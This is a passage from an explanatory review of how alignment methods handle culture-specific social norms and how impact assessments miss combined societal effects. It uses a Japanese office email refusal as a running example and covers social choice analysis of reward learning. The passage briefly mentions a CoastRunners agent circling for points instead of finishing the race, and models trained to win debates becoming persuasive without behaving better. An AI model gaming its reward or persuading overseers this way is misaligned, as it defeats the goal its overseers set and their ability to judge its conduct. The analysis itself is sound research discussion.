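# Cultural norms in AI alignment and compound effects in AI impact assessment

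## What social norms, alignment and impact assessment are

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the work of making an AI system follow a stated target, such as a user's instructions, people's preferences, a set of values or a community's norms. An impact assessment is a structured account of whom a system may affect and how, which an organisation usually prepares before releasing the system. Critics say that alignment methods cannot represent norms that belong to a culture or social setting, and that impact assessments miss effects that many systems, users and institutions produce together.

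Email assistants show how both problems could arise in one product. Gmail and Outlook can both draft messages. Suppose an office worker in Osaka uses one of them to refuse a task from her superior. Refusals in Japanese business writing tend to be apologetic and indirect, while American ones tend to be direct. An American-style draft would not fit Japanese norms of politeness. If millions of people sent such drafts, their colleagues might get used to the bluntness, and the norms themselves might start to change.

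Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) tested part of this account in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*. They analysed emails by 86 Japanese and 89 American employees, who each wrote three messages to a boss in their own language: one unaided, one with a direct AI draft on offer and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft on offer. The situations were asking a favour, disagreeing and refusing a task. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words. Unaided, the Japanese participants used more of these markers than the Americans. With the direct draft, the Japanese participants' count fell 3.7 below their unaided level, while with the indirect draft it changed by only 0.23. The Americans' count changed by 4.9 with the indirect draft and 0.53 with the direct one.

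The lopsidedness makes sense given how little people edited, which is the main thing the experiment shows. On average, more than 85% of the words in the finished emails came from the draft. Writers who keep nearly all of a draft end up close to its style, so how much their writing changes depends mostly on how different their own style was to begin with. The researchers also chose the drafts that contrasted most, which made an effect more likely to appear. Nobody sent the emails, and a single session cannot show whether anyone's sense of politeness changed.

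In the same paper, however, three current models all wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese than when prompted in English (10.48 markers per 100 words on average, against 7.75). The models had therefore picked up some of the Japanese style, so the worker in Osaka, typing in Japanese, would probably get a better draft than the worst one in the experiment.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 118 people in India and the United States wrote short texts, including an email requesting leave. Some of them had inline suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. A simple classifier could tell the Indian emails from the American ones 82.9% of the time when people wrote alone and 60% of the time when they had suggestions. Since 36 of the 65 assisted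 writers were Indian, always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time. The sample is small, with one such email per person, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more mixed. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to guess an author's native language, out of eight groups, from the abstracts of computational linguistics papers. Their better classifier was right 73% of the time for papers up to 2015 and 63% for papers from 2023 to 2025. Most of that decline came before chatbots, between the first period and 2016–2022, when neural machine translation spread. Only this earlier drop was statistically significant, so language models may be continuing a trend that older tools began. They could still speed it up. When Utami and Sasano had recent models rewrite the abstracts,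 the traces of native language faded by more than they had across the whole period.

### The two claims at full strength

The first claim is about what the usual methods can represent, so it goes further than the uncontroversial observation that some models handle some cultures badly. Those methods record individuals' choices and merge them into one standard for a good reply. But a norm consists of expectations that people have about one another in a particular situation. If the methods can't represent those expectations, hiring more raters, or raters from more countries, will change the average without capturing the norm.

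The second claim is that the assessments of individual products could all be accurate and still leave the products' combined effect on society unexamined. The maker of each email assistant could truthfully report that its drafts are acceptable, that users can edit them, and that any one message does almost no harm. But none of these reports would cover a change in how a country writes, because no single product causes it.

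Both claims have serious replies. Models trained with the usual methods write differently in Japanese, which is hard to explain if those methods erase cultural norms altogether. The remaining disagreement is over whether such a model has learned the norm or only the phrases that usually go with it. A model that has learned only the phrases may use the wrong ones when the situation changes in a way the language of the prompt doesn't reveal, for example when the boss is also an old friend. Impact assessments can cover more than one system, but it is an open question whether assessors widen the scope in this way and whether they can measure anything once they have.

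### Preferences, values, moral judgments and norms

In alignment work, a preference is a choice of one option over another, as when a rater picks the better of two replies. A value is a general goal or priority, such as equality, that a person or group applies across situations. A moral judgment is a verdict that some conduct is right or wrong ("lying is wrong"), and it carries more force than etiquette. A social norm is a rule for how to behave in a certain kind of situation, which people follow because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't.

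The distinctions between values, morals and norms come from *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), which draws them from the social sciences. The paper also reports a common view in that literature that cultures differ less in which values they hold than in how much weight they give each one, and that this weighting affects which norms people notice and enforce. Two offices can both value respect, for example, but one may show it by apologising at length and the other by not wasting the boss's time. A system that correctly recognises that an office values respect can therefore still follow the wrong norm for showing it.

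The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives the most useful account of norms for this purpose in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). On her view, a social norm exists in a group when enough people know of a rule, take it to apply to a certain type of situation, and prefer to follow it only as long as they have two expectations. The empirical expectation is that enough others follow the rule in such situations. The normative expectation is that enough others expect them to follow it, and may punish them if they do not. What counts as "enough" differs from person to person.

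For Bicchieri, norms differ from habits because following a norm depends on what we expect of other people. She brushes her teeth whether or not other people do, but she would not ask for a salary in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority. Moral rules also differ from norms, because they need not depend on such expectations. A person who thinks lying is wrong may keep telling the truth among liars, while someone who was only following a norm of honesty would have little reason to.

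In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, second best if both cooperate, third best if both defect, and worst by cooperating alone. Each does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get only their third-best outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), Bicchieri proposes that a norm of cooperation changes the game. For players who hold the right expectations, joint cooperation becomes the best outcome and joint defection the second best, while a mismatch is worse for both. Each player then wants to match the other, so the game has two stable outcomes, and which one the players reach depends on what each expects.

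A survey of landlords shows why adding up individual preferences cannot reveal a norm. In the early 1970s, interviewers asked landlords in Oregon whether they would rent to an unmarried couple. All of them said yes, but they estimated that only half of other landlords would. A landlord who cares about his standing in the trade and believes that half his peers would refuse has some reason to refuse as well. In principle, a couple could fail to find a flat in a town where no landlord personally objects. To discover this, a researcher has to ask people what they expect of each other in that situation. A rater's choice between two email drafts may rest on similar expectations, but the click records only the choice.

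Brennan, Eriksson, Goodin and Southwood define norms differently. In their view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members hold attitudes that support it and a significant proportion know this. They would probably deny that the Oregon landlords had a norm against unmarried couples, since none of the landlords seemed to support one personally. Lawless, in *Social Norms and Social Practices*, objects to defining norms through individuals' attitudes, which in his view wrongly makes those attitudes more basic than the norms. Whatever its philosophical merits, Bicchieri's account has a practical advantage, because researchers can measure its parts separately by asking people what they think others do and what they think others approve of.

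### How developers align a language model

Companies vary the details, but the usual process runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers train a network on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The resulting model can imitate many styles, including Japanese business letters to the extent that the text contains them. This stage is pretraining.
2. Raters compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers may instead write down principles and have a model do the comparing. Often they have first trained the model to imitate good example replies.
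3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on these comparisons. It gives any reply a single score, which estimates how much raters would favour it.
4. The first model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train on the comparisons directly.
5. Developers test the result for usefulness, safety and other properties, and go back to an earlier step if they dislike what they find.

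A norm can be lost at several of these points. Pretraining mostly shows a model what people write, and Bicchieri points out that prohibitions are hard to learn by observation, because nobody sees the forbidden act and its absence could have other causes. Text has one advantage over silent observation, since people also write etiquette guides and complain about rude colleagues. At the rating stage, the person comparing two refusals is usually from outside that office.

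A reward model can in principle account for different cultural norms even though it gives each reply a single score, because it reads the prompt along with the reply. It could score an apology highly in a Japanese email to a superior and poorly in an American one. It can learn this only if the prompt includes the setting and the raters know the norm. Developers can also state the rule in written principles.

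Published research mostly addresses norms indirectly. Dönmez and Falenska reviewed 281 papers on the social side of alignment from the main archive of computational linguistics. In the 75 that treated alignment as optimising for preferences, the values, morals and norms behind those preferences typically appeared only through the ratings. The review covers only published work in one field, and commercial developers may do more than they publish.

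### How an impact assessment works

An assessor of the email assistant would first describe what it does, which model it runs on and who will use it. She would then set the scope, meaning the uses, places and period the assessment covers. Next, she would identify the people the assistant may affect, including those who receive the emails as well as those who write them. She would list possible harms and rate each one, commonly by likelihood and severity. The team would propose mitigations, such as a setting for formality, and a person with authority would sign off on the remaining risk. Laws and standards add their own requirements.

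Assessments of this kind are often called "sociotechnical", meaning that people, institutions and machines jointly determine what a technology does. The term grew out of research by Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London, who studied British coal mines around 1950. They found that new machinery disappointed its owners partly because it broke up the small teams miners had worked in.

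In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the idea to generative AI. They criticise an older habit in safety engineering of checking each component for possible failures and treating the sum of those checks as a verdict on the whole. They argue that this fails where people and software interact freely, and they propose evaluation at three layers instead. For misinformation, evaluators would test whether a model produces false statements (capability), whether people in a real setting come to believe them (human interaction), and whether public trust in shared sources of information suffers (systemic impact). Since researchers at a large developer were already arguing for a wider view in 2023, the second claim has to be about what assessors do and can measure, not whether the idea had occurred to them.

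The systemic layer is where compound effects belong. A compound effect is an effect on society that arises from several systems, uses or rounds of use together and that nobody can read off any one of them. Four kinds are worth keeping apart:

- Addition: many small effects add up, as when one curt email bothers nobody but a large share of a country's office mail becomes curt.
- Correlated failure: separate deployments fail the same people or cases because they share models, data or methods.
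- Feedback: a system's output changes the people or data that later shape the system, as when AI-drafted emails end up in training text, or readers who have got used to them become raters.
- The crossing of a threshold: a gradual change has little visible effect up to some point and a large one beyond it.

When failures are correlated, changing supplier may not help. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people who write with language models converge in style even when the models come from different companies. Convergence is not in itself failure, but if the shared style is wrong for a refusal in Osaka, a competitor's assistant may well get the same refusal wrong.

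Thresholds matter for norms in particular because, as Bicchieri defines them, each person keeps to a norm only while enough others seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an honest community into which a large group of thieves moves. People stop expecting honesty, then stop seeing a reason to be honest themselves, and the norm disappears. Apologetic refusals could disappear in the same way. Their share of office mail might shrink for years while most people still felt bound to apologise, and then the practice might collapse quickly as that share fell below one person's threshold after another. An assessor who measured the effect of a single assistant during the slow decline, and multiplied it by the number of users, would badly underestimate the eventual effect.

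## Deciding what the system should be aligned to

Before anyone collects ratings, the developers of an assistant have to decide what would count as good behaviour. The philosopher Iason Gabriel set out the main options in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). A system could do what a person tells it, what she means, what her behaviour suggests she prefers, what she would prefer if informed and rational, or what is good for her. It could also follow moral values, or principles that people have agreed on through a fair procedure. For the worker in Osaka who has to refuse a task from her boss, these options would apply roughly as follows.

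| Target | What it can express about the norm | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions | Whatever she spells out, such as "apologise first" | Whatever she takes for granted, which is most of etiquette |
| Intentions | Her wish to refuse without giving offence | What gives offence in that office |
| Revealed preferences | Her habit of picking apologetic drafts | Whether she likes them or thinks her boss expects them |
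| Informed preferences | The draft she would pick if she knew how he would react | Whether his expectations deserve to be met |
| Interests | The cost to her of a damaged working relationship | What she owes him |
| Values | That respect matters | How a subordinate shows respect in writing |
| Agreed principles | A rule such as "follow local etiquette unless it harms someone" | What the local etiquette is |

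Following instructions to the letter is the easiest option to reject, because the result may not be what the person wanted. King Midas got exactly what he asked for, and a program that had learned to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners went in circles collecting points and never finished the race. A system that acts on what people mean avoids this problem, but Gabriel points out that it may need to understand the surrounding culture, institutions and practices to work out what they mean. So even developers who only want an assistant to carry out the user's intentions need it to know the relevant cultural norms.

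Gabriel objects to treating revealed preferences as authoritative. People prefer things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious, and people with few opportunities may want less because they have learned to expect less. Better information would not remove malicious preferences. Values look more promising, and *Position* (2024), a paper on how people and AI systems align with each other, adopts them as its main goal. It also lists two difficulties that Gabriel's view leaves open: which values to choose, and who should choose them.

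### The case against preferences

Few researchers now defend aligning AI to raw preferences alone. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an "emerging consensus" that revealed preferences are not enough for robust alignment, but notes that existing methods still rely on them heavily. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case against this reliance.

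They start from the fact that a preference ranks two options without recording why. Many alignment methods assume that a person picks option c with a probability proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]), where U is how much she values an outcome, E averages over the outcomes that might follow, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. Suppose 73% of raters choose an apologetic draft over a blunt one. With β set to 1, the formula puts the apologetic draft one point ahead. The lead is the same whether the raters enjoy apologies, think a Japanese boss would expect one, or simply like longer emails.

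Raters' reasons matter when the situation changes. If the boss replies that there is no need to be so formal, a rater who had been thinking of the boss's expectations would choose differently, but one who likes long emails would not. The original clicks don't show which kind of rater made them, so a model trained on them may predict the wrong choice after the boss's reply.

Another problem is that norms can depend on earlier events. Standard reward learning scores a course of action by adding up a reward for each step, and each reward depends only on the situation at that step and the action taken. But whether it is rude to turn down a task today may depend on whether the worker promised last week to do it. The score can reflect that promise only if the description of today's situation includes it. A chatbot can reread its own conversation, but it usually has no access to what two colleagues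 said in a corridor.

Preferences also depend on other people. When a system serves many people, a traditional proposal is to maximise a weighted sum of their utilities, U = w₁U₁ + … + wₙUₙ. The economist John Harsanyi proved that this form follows if everyone, including the system, obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, people share the same beliefs, and the system must prefer whatever everybody prefers. The Oregon landlords, for example, were willing to rent to unmarried couples but doubted that their peers were. If each Uᵢ records only what a landlord personally wants, renting scores higher in every term and therefore in the sum, which leaves out the suspected norm. Refusing may score higher in some terms, and can then score higher in the sum, if each Uᵢ also includes what the landlord fears other landlords would think of him.

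So a utility function can include the effect of a norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this and describe models in which one person's utility depends on other people's, or on social norms as Bicchieri defines them. They object that these models still treat the resulting preference as final, which leaves no way to ask whether the norm is a good influence on the landlord. That objection is fair, but it is different from the claim that preferences cannot represent norms at all. That claim is mathematically false in its strongest form, but it holds in practice because a rater's click does not contain the information needed to fill in the extra terms.

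The same paper also offers some support for current methods. Raters answer questions such as how well a reply follows the instructions or whether it is harmless, and seldom report what they personally want. Their answers are judgments of how good a reply is as a thing of its kind. On this reading, developers who say they are aligning models with human preferences are already aligning them with standards for a role, and the raters' choices are evidence about those standards.

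Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that developers state the role and train for it openly. A general-purpose assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. It should be unsure about what the user wants, admit when neither of two options is clearly better, respect the user's values and avoid harming others. The people affected would negotiate the details. The paper is a research agenda, although it counts existing training for helpfulness and harmlessness as a first step. It only partly resolves the Osaka case, because it describes the assistant's role, while the norm about apologising belongs to the worker's role towards her boss. A good assistant would have to know that norm as well.

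### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) doubt that principles written in plain text are enough to fix the problem, even though a principle can include its own reasons. Suppose a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam and the system's only guidance is to be helpful. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without answering. Each is a defensible reading of "helpful", and the word does not guarantee that the system will choose the same one next time. The example is hypothetical, so it does not show how often a capable model would change its choice.

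Their alternative is what they call thick models of value: structured representations that limit what can count as a value or norm, as a grammar limits what can count as a sentence, without dictating what anyone should value. One requirement for a norm could be that a community actually practises or accepts it, and another could be that it helps people cooperate. Such a model would also record what an act means. In some settings people bow to express respect, and a high score for bowing does not capture that.

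Researchers have built and tested one example, moral graph elicitation. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as what ChatGPT should say to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants began with a preference, like telling her that the Bible forbids it. When the interviewer asked what they would pay attention to in choosing a response, they mentioned considerations such as whether she had a chance to talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one such value to another in that situation would have become wiser, and the researchers linked these judgments into a graph to find the values ranked wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't ranked wisest.

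That is a good result for an emotive topic, but it shows only that Americans accepted a way of choosing values. The method does not include getting a model to act on the winning values, and values are not yet norms. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

They also cite work closer to norms, which uses "norm-augmented Markov games", simplified mathematical worlds with several agents. In these games, a learner infers a norm when a group behaves in a way that its members' own desires cannot explain. If Oregon's landlords had kept turning away couples whose rent they wanted, such a learner might have inferred a norm. This matches Bicchieri's account well. However, an office is much messier than a Markov game, and the paper lists how to translate rules in ordinary language into such structures as an open question.

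### Societies without a single standard

All of these proposals look for a better target, but Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, question whether "alignment" is a useful idea at all. The term suggests that a society has a common goal underneath its disagreements. They think societies get by despite deep disagreements that no argument will remove, because societies have ways of settling conflicts, including norms. Norms differ from one setting to the next, so a comedy-writing assistant should say things that a customer-service assistant should not.

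Their definition of a norm differs from Bicchieri's. They define a convention as a pattern of behaviour that people repeat because of precedent, and a sanction as any word or act that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is normative when a convention of sanctioning, shared across a large group of strangers, encourages it or discourages its opposite. A developer who accepts this definition would look at what people praise and punish, and would not need to find out what they expect of each other. Observing sanctions is easier, but the developer will find few to observe wherever everyone complies.

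Some norms are explicit, like laws and proverbs. Others are implicit, meaning the community has no standard way of putting them into words. Most people can tell when someone is standing too close, but they could not state a rule that covers every case. If refusing a boss is governed partly by implicit norms, written principles and carefully worded prompts will not fully capture how to do it, and the system will have to learn from examples. Leibo and colleagues also separate norms among strangers from what is appropriate between friends, which depends on their shared history. Both apply to a worker whose boss is an old friend.

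The theory gives developers some reason for optimism. An old puzzle in AI safety was how to get a cleaning robot to throw away stray sweet wrappers but put aside stray phones. Researchers assumed they would have to specify such common sense in a reward function, and expected this to be very hard. Leibo and colleagues reply that language models can already make this distinction, and that a user can simply ask for what a human janitor would do. In their view, a typical failure now is that the system loses track of which role it is playing. If they are right, pretraining has supplied much of what preference data lacks, and the remaining difficulty is to work out which setting the system is in and keep to it. They discuss "norm-sensitive" systems built around sanctioning, but the paper offers only a theory, and they say a theory can be judged only by its usefulness.

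In the abstract of her talk *Alignment is social*, Gillian Hadfield, who works on law and AI, argues that human societies achieve alignment through institutions rather than by giving people the same preferences or averaging the ones they have. In her account, formal and informal processes classify behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable, and people adjust to the classification. She proposes that developers build agents that can recognise and follow such classifications, train models to justify their behaviour in ways that hold up in debate, and set up human juries to oversee what models do. The abstract reports no tests of these ideas.

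Juries are attractive because jurors hear a particular case and can ask what was normal in that setting. They would be better suited to judging a hiring dispute than the wording of millions of emails. Under the debate proposal, a model that learns to win arguments about its conduct may become persuasive without behaving any better.

### Thick description

Anthropologists have long argued that the meaning of an act depends on its context. Clifford Geertz's standard example, borrowed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, is that a twitch and a wink are the same quick movement of the eyelid. A "thick description" includes whatever distinguishes them. Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, recalls Geertz's work on cockfights in Bali, where men staked a large part of a year's income at even odds on a bird that was clearly outmatched. An algorithm that inferred preferences from these bets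 would classify the men as bad gamblers. Geertz explained that they were showing loyalty and saving face.

Orlowski, Norhashim and Koh (2025), in *Too Much Alignment; Not Enough Culture*, apply the idea to language models. They set three conditions for cultural alignment: the model represents a limited cultural context, its replies can carry layers of cultural meaning, and each reply reflects the context and intent in the user's prompt. Under their proposal, developers would choose a specific context instead of trying to cover "culture" as a whole, gather data from it with the help of social scientists, and evaluate the result with ethnographic methods, such as studying how people use the system in real settings. They have not built or tested a system that follows the proposal.

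They conclude that cultural alignment belongs to individual interactions, so a model as a whole cannot have it. That seems too strong. A model that usually handles refusals well in Japanese offices is better aligned with those offices than one that usually fails, and a developer choosing between them needs to be able to say so. The account also makes users the judges of cultural meaning, but in the Osaka case the person who takes offence is the boss, who never saw the prompt. Time is also an obstacle. Anthropological fieldwork takes one to three years, and Schmer-Galunder, who is sympathetic to the approach, calls it an impractical alternative.

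### What published research specifies

Dönmez and Falenska's review of 281 papers is the best evidence available on how far alignment researchers make these choices explicit, though how they selected the papers affects what it can show. They searched more than 34,000 English abstracts from 2022 to August 2025 and kept the 1,089 papers that matched at least two of seven keywords, such as "alignment", "value" and "moral". They then removed clusters on other subjects, such as medicine and code generation, which left 790. Three master's students read the titles and abstracts and judged that 497 papers were about alignment and that 291 of these had a social side. They dropped ten that went beyond text, leaving 281.

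The students also labelled each paper's alignment target. The most common label was "underspecified", with 69 papers, or about a quarter. Safety came next with 62, and 33 papers had a cultural target. The students labelled from titles and abstracts, so some of the 69 may well state their target clearly in the full text. The published agreement figures do not cover the target labels. They do cover whether a paper was about alignment at all, where the students' agreement reached 0.80 by the end of their training, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

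Dönmez and Falenska then read in full the papers on values, morals and culture, along with selected papers from the other groups. They found that researchers often failed to define the population whose judgments counted and rarely gave a theoretical reason for their choices. Safety researchers, for example, often took their standards from existing datasets without checking whether those standards suited the people who would use the system. The review gives no counts for these findings, so it is hard to tell how common each failing is. The search may also have missed some of the most relevant work, because Dönmez and Falenska left out the keyword "norm", which brought up too many irrelevant papers. The review is therefore better evidence that much of the field is vague about its target than that the field ignores norms.

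### Do norms need to be represented at all?

Defenders of current practice can answer that the critics exaggerate how much societies differ. Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgments about cooperative behaviour, including helping kin, returning favours and deferring to superiors. Nearly all the judgments they found were approving. Dönmez and Falenska draw on a similar idea when they suggest a "moral floor", based on the philosopher Bernard Gert's account of common morality. Every system would avoid serious harm, deception and coercion. Local norms would apply above that floor, and individual users' settings would apply within those norms.

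Relying on shared morality works well for some requests. An assistant asked to help blackmail a colleague can refuse without knowing anything about the office. But the Osaka worker and her American counterpart may both believe in deferring to a superior and still write different emails, both morally acceptable. Shared morality lets developers do without local norms in many of the cases where a mistake would be worst, but it doesn't help them represent the local norms they still need.

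A second answer is that people need not agree on values if they can agree on a fair way of choosing principles. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that without a fair process, some people will impose their views on the rest. Gabriel has since developed the idea with Geoff Keeling into an explicitly political account of alignment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add the practical argument that it is much easier to agree on some rules for a particular kind of system than on how to rank every possible outcome. Where there is no agreement, developers could use the rules that people would probably accept if they bargained, or let each group run its own system as long as it does little harm to outsiders.

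This is a strong reply to the worry about whose values should win, but it leaves most of the problem about norms unsolved. Participants in a fair procedure might well settle on "follow the etiquette of the user's workplace", and the system would then have to know that etiquette. Predicting what people would accept if they bargained also requires a good idea of what they expect from each other. A procedure could avoid this by choosing one style for everyone, which might even be fair, but the worker in Osaka would still have a draft she could not send.

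The last reply is that some norms should not be followed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that many norms are oppressive, and Leibo and colleagues accept that shared standards can keep bad behaviour in place. Suppose Oregon's landlords had used an AI assistant to answer applicants, and it had learned perfectly what each landlord believed the others would do. It might have turned away unmarried couples on behalf of landlords who had no objection to them, and an assistant that ignored the supposed norm would have done better.

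An assistant that understood the norm could have done better still by warning a landlord that the disapproval he expected might never come, or by telling a couple what obstacles they faced. Unjust norms are therefore a reason for a system not to obey every norm it can represent, but not a reason to leave norms out. Deciding which norms are unjust is harder. A rater in Chicago may see an apologetic refusal as a sign of an oppressive hierarchy, while the woman writing it sees ordinary good manners. Gabriel points out that facts about what people believe cannot settle what is right, so developers cannot learn whether it is fair to expect the apology from either surveys of offices in Osaka or the opinions of raters in Chicago.

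## Collecting people's judgments and combining them

Once developers have chosen a target, most of them turn raters' comparisons into a score for each reply. This statistical step is also a way of counting votes, and counting the same votes differently can change which reply wins.

### How comparisons become a score

The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Each reply has a score u, and the probability that a rater picks reply a over reply b is

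P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

The formula depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives the higher-scoring reply an 88% chance. Training looks for the scores that would make people's actual clicks most probable. The resulting reward model can also score replies that nobody has rated.

The formula gives each reply a single score for all raters. This is reasonable if raters share the same underlying preferences and sometimes misjudge, because their errors average out. If they come from communities with different norms, their disagreement is informative, but the formula still treats it as error. Suppose 60 of 100 raters choose an apologetic draft over a blunt one. The apologetic draft scores about 0.4 points higher whether all the raters were wavering or 60 would always choose it and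 40 never would.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model. Examples include the rater's background, the day of the week and how she understood her instructions.

### The vote inside the score

They proved that when such context is hidden, the learned scores rank replies in the same order as a Borda count would. In a Borda count with three options, each voter gives two points to her favourite, one to her second choice and none to her last. Ranking options by these points gives the same order as ranking them by how often they beat a randomly chosen rival.

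The proof relies on the fact that fitting the model adjusts each reply's score until its predicted average win rate equals its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the reply that wins more often on average must have the higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published it before Bradley and Terry.

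Suppose a hundred raters judge three drafts of a refusal. Draft X has a long apology, Y a short one and Z none. Sixty raters rank X over Y over Z, and forty rank Y over Z over X.

| Draft | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X, long apology | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Y, short apology | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Z, no apology | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Sixty percent of raters prefer X to both Y and Z, but Y has the most points, so the learned score ranks Y first. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to all the pairwise choices puts Y's score about 0.31 above X's, and X's about 1.24 above Z's. A developer who trusted those scores would predict that 58% of raters prefer Y to X, but only 40% do.

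Y may be a reasonable winner, since nobody ranks it last, while forty people rank X last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable replies over ones backed by a narrower majority, and note the standard complaint that this rewards blandness. But a bland reply may be the best option for an assistant that has to send everyone the same draft.

The influence of Z is harder to defend. Without Z, X beats Y by 60 to 40. Every rater thinks Y is better than Z, yet including Z changes whether X or Y wins. So the result depends partly on which drafts the developers happened to generate. Halpern and colleagues point to a related problem. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and adding paraphrases can change the scores even though nobody's preferences have changed.

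Raters can exploit this by misreporting their preferences. If the sixty pretended to prefer Z to Y, the totals would be X 120, Z 100 and Y 80, and their favourite, X, would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to do this. Paid raters probably seldom care enough, but an organised group giving feedback on a politically sensitive subject might.

The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn evenly at random and a reward model that can give any reply any score. Some developers also depart from these conditions deliberately. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments first reduce the votes on each pair to a single majority label. Training on those labels ranks replies by how many majority contests they win, which is Copeland's rule, and would put X first.

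### Strong feelings and small majorities

Pooling judgments is sometimes harmless, even with a Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value if hidden context spreads people's valuations around the average in the same way for every reply. The two rankings can differ when some people care far more than others about particular replies.

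Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point of value when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain twenty points. Mentioning it is worth 3.2 points on average, but 80% of users would choose the answer that leaves it out. They also prove that no method can always recover average value from such comparisons, however many it has.

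They tested the effect of pooling on a real dataset from Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful reply in half of its comparisons and the less harmful reply in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then gave them pairs of safe and unsafe replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on harmlessness scored the unsafe reply higher for 3.7% of the prompts, the one trained on helpfulness for 52.4%, and the one trained on both for 25.1%. The hidden context here was the question raters had answered, not their culture, but a reward model cannot distinguish the two.

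The same experiment suggests that developers can at least detect the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues modified the reward model to estimate a range of scores for each reply. In one version, the text accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the combined data. A drop like that shows that something outside the text is dividing the raters, but not what it is.

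Suppose two communities have opposite norms. In one, which has 55% of the users, a refusal must open with an apology. In the other, which has 45%, an opening apology seems insincere. Any single reply is wrong for at least 45% of users, and picking one at random each time does no better. A system that knew each user's community could give everyone a suitable reply.

Later training can further disadvantage the smaller community. In the standard theory, training multiplies how often a model gives a reply by exp(k × score), where k is larger the further developers let the model move from its starting point. If people prefer the apologetic reply by 55–45, its score is 0.2 points higher. A model that gave both replies equally often before this training would, at k = 20, give the apologetic one 98% of the time, and the smaller community would almost never see the reply it considers normal.

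Pooled clicks would look the same if the whole population were nearly indifferent and each person chose the apology 55% of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per rater cannot separate a divided population from an indifferent one, whereas two per rater can reveal the different types of rater under certain conditions. In the divided population, each person makes the same choice both times, while in the indifferent one, a person's two choices agree only about half the time. Developers lose this evidence if they don't keep a record of which rater made each click.

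### Choosing a rule openly

Social choice theory studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its best-known result is the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem of 1951. Suppose a rule must turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. It should rank a above b if everybody does, and its order for a and b should depend only on how people order those two. Arrow proved that only a dictatorship, in which one person's ranking always prevails, meets all these conditions. Borda count breaks the last condition, which is why Z could determine whether X or Y ranked higher.

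*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should choose a rule for combining judgments deliberately, since every rule has some defect. It gives an example with 23 voters and three options, in which majorities prefer A to B (12 to 11), B to C (13 to 10), and C to A (15 to 8). Borda count picks C. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, picks A. Ranked pairs, which resolves the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, picks B. Someone who says the system should do what most people want therefore still has to specify a rule.

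Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, test reward learning against two conditions from this literature:

- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers a to b, then a must score higher than b.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model is able to produce that ranking, then it must do so.

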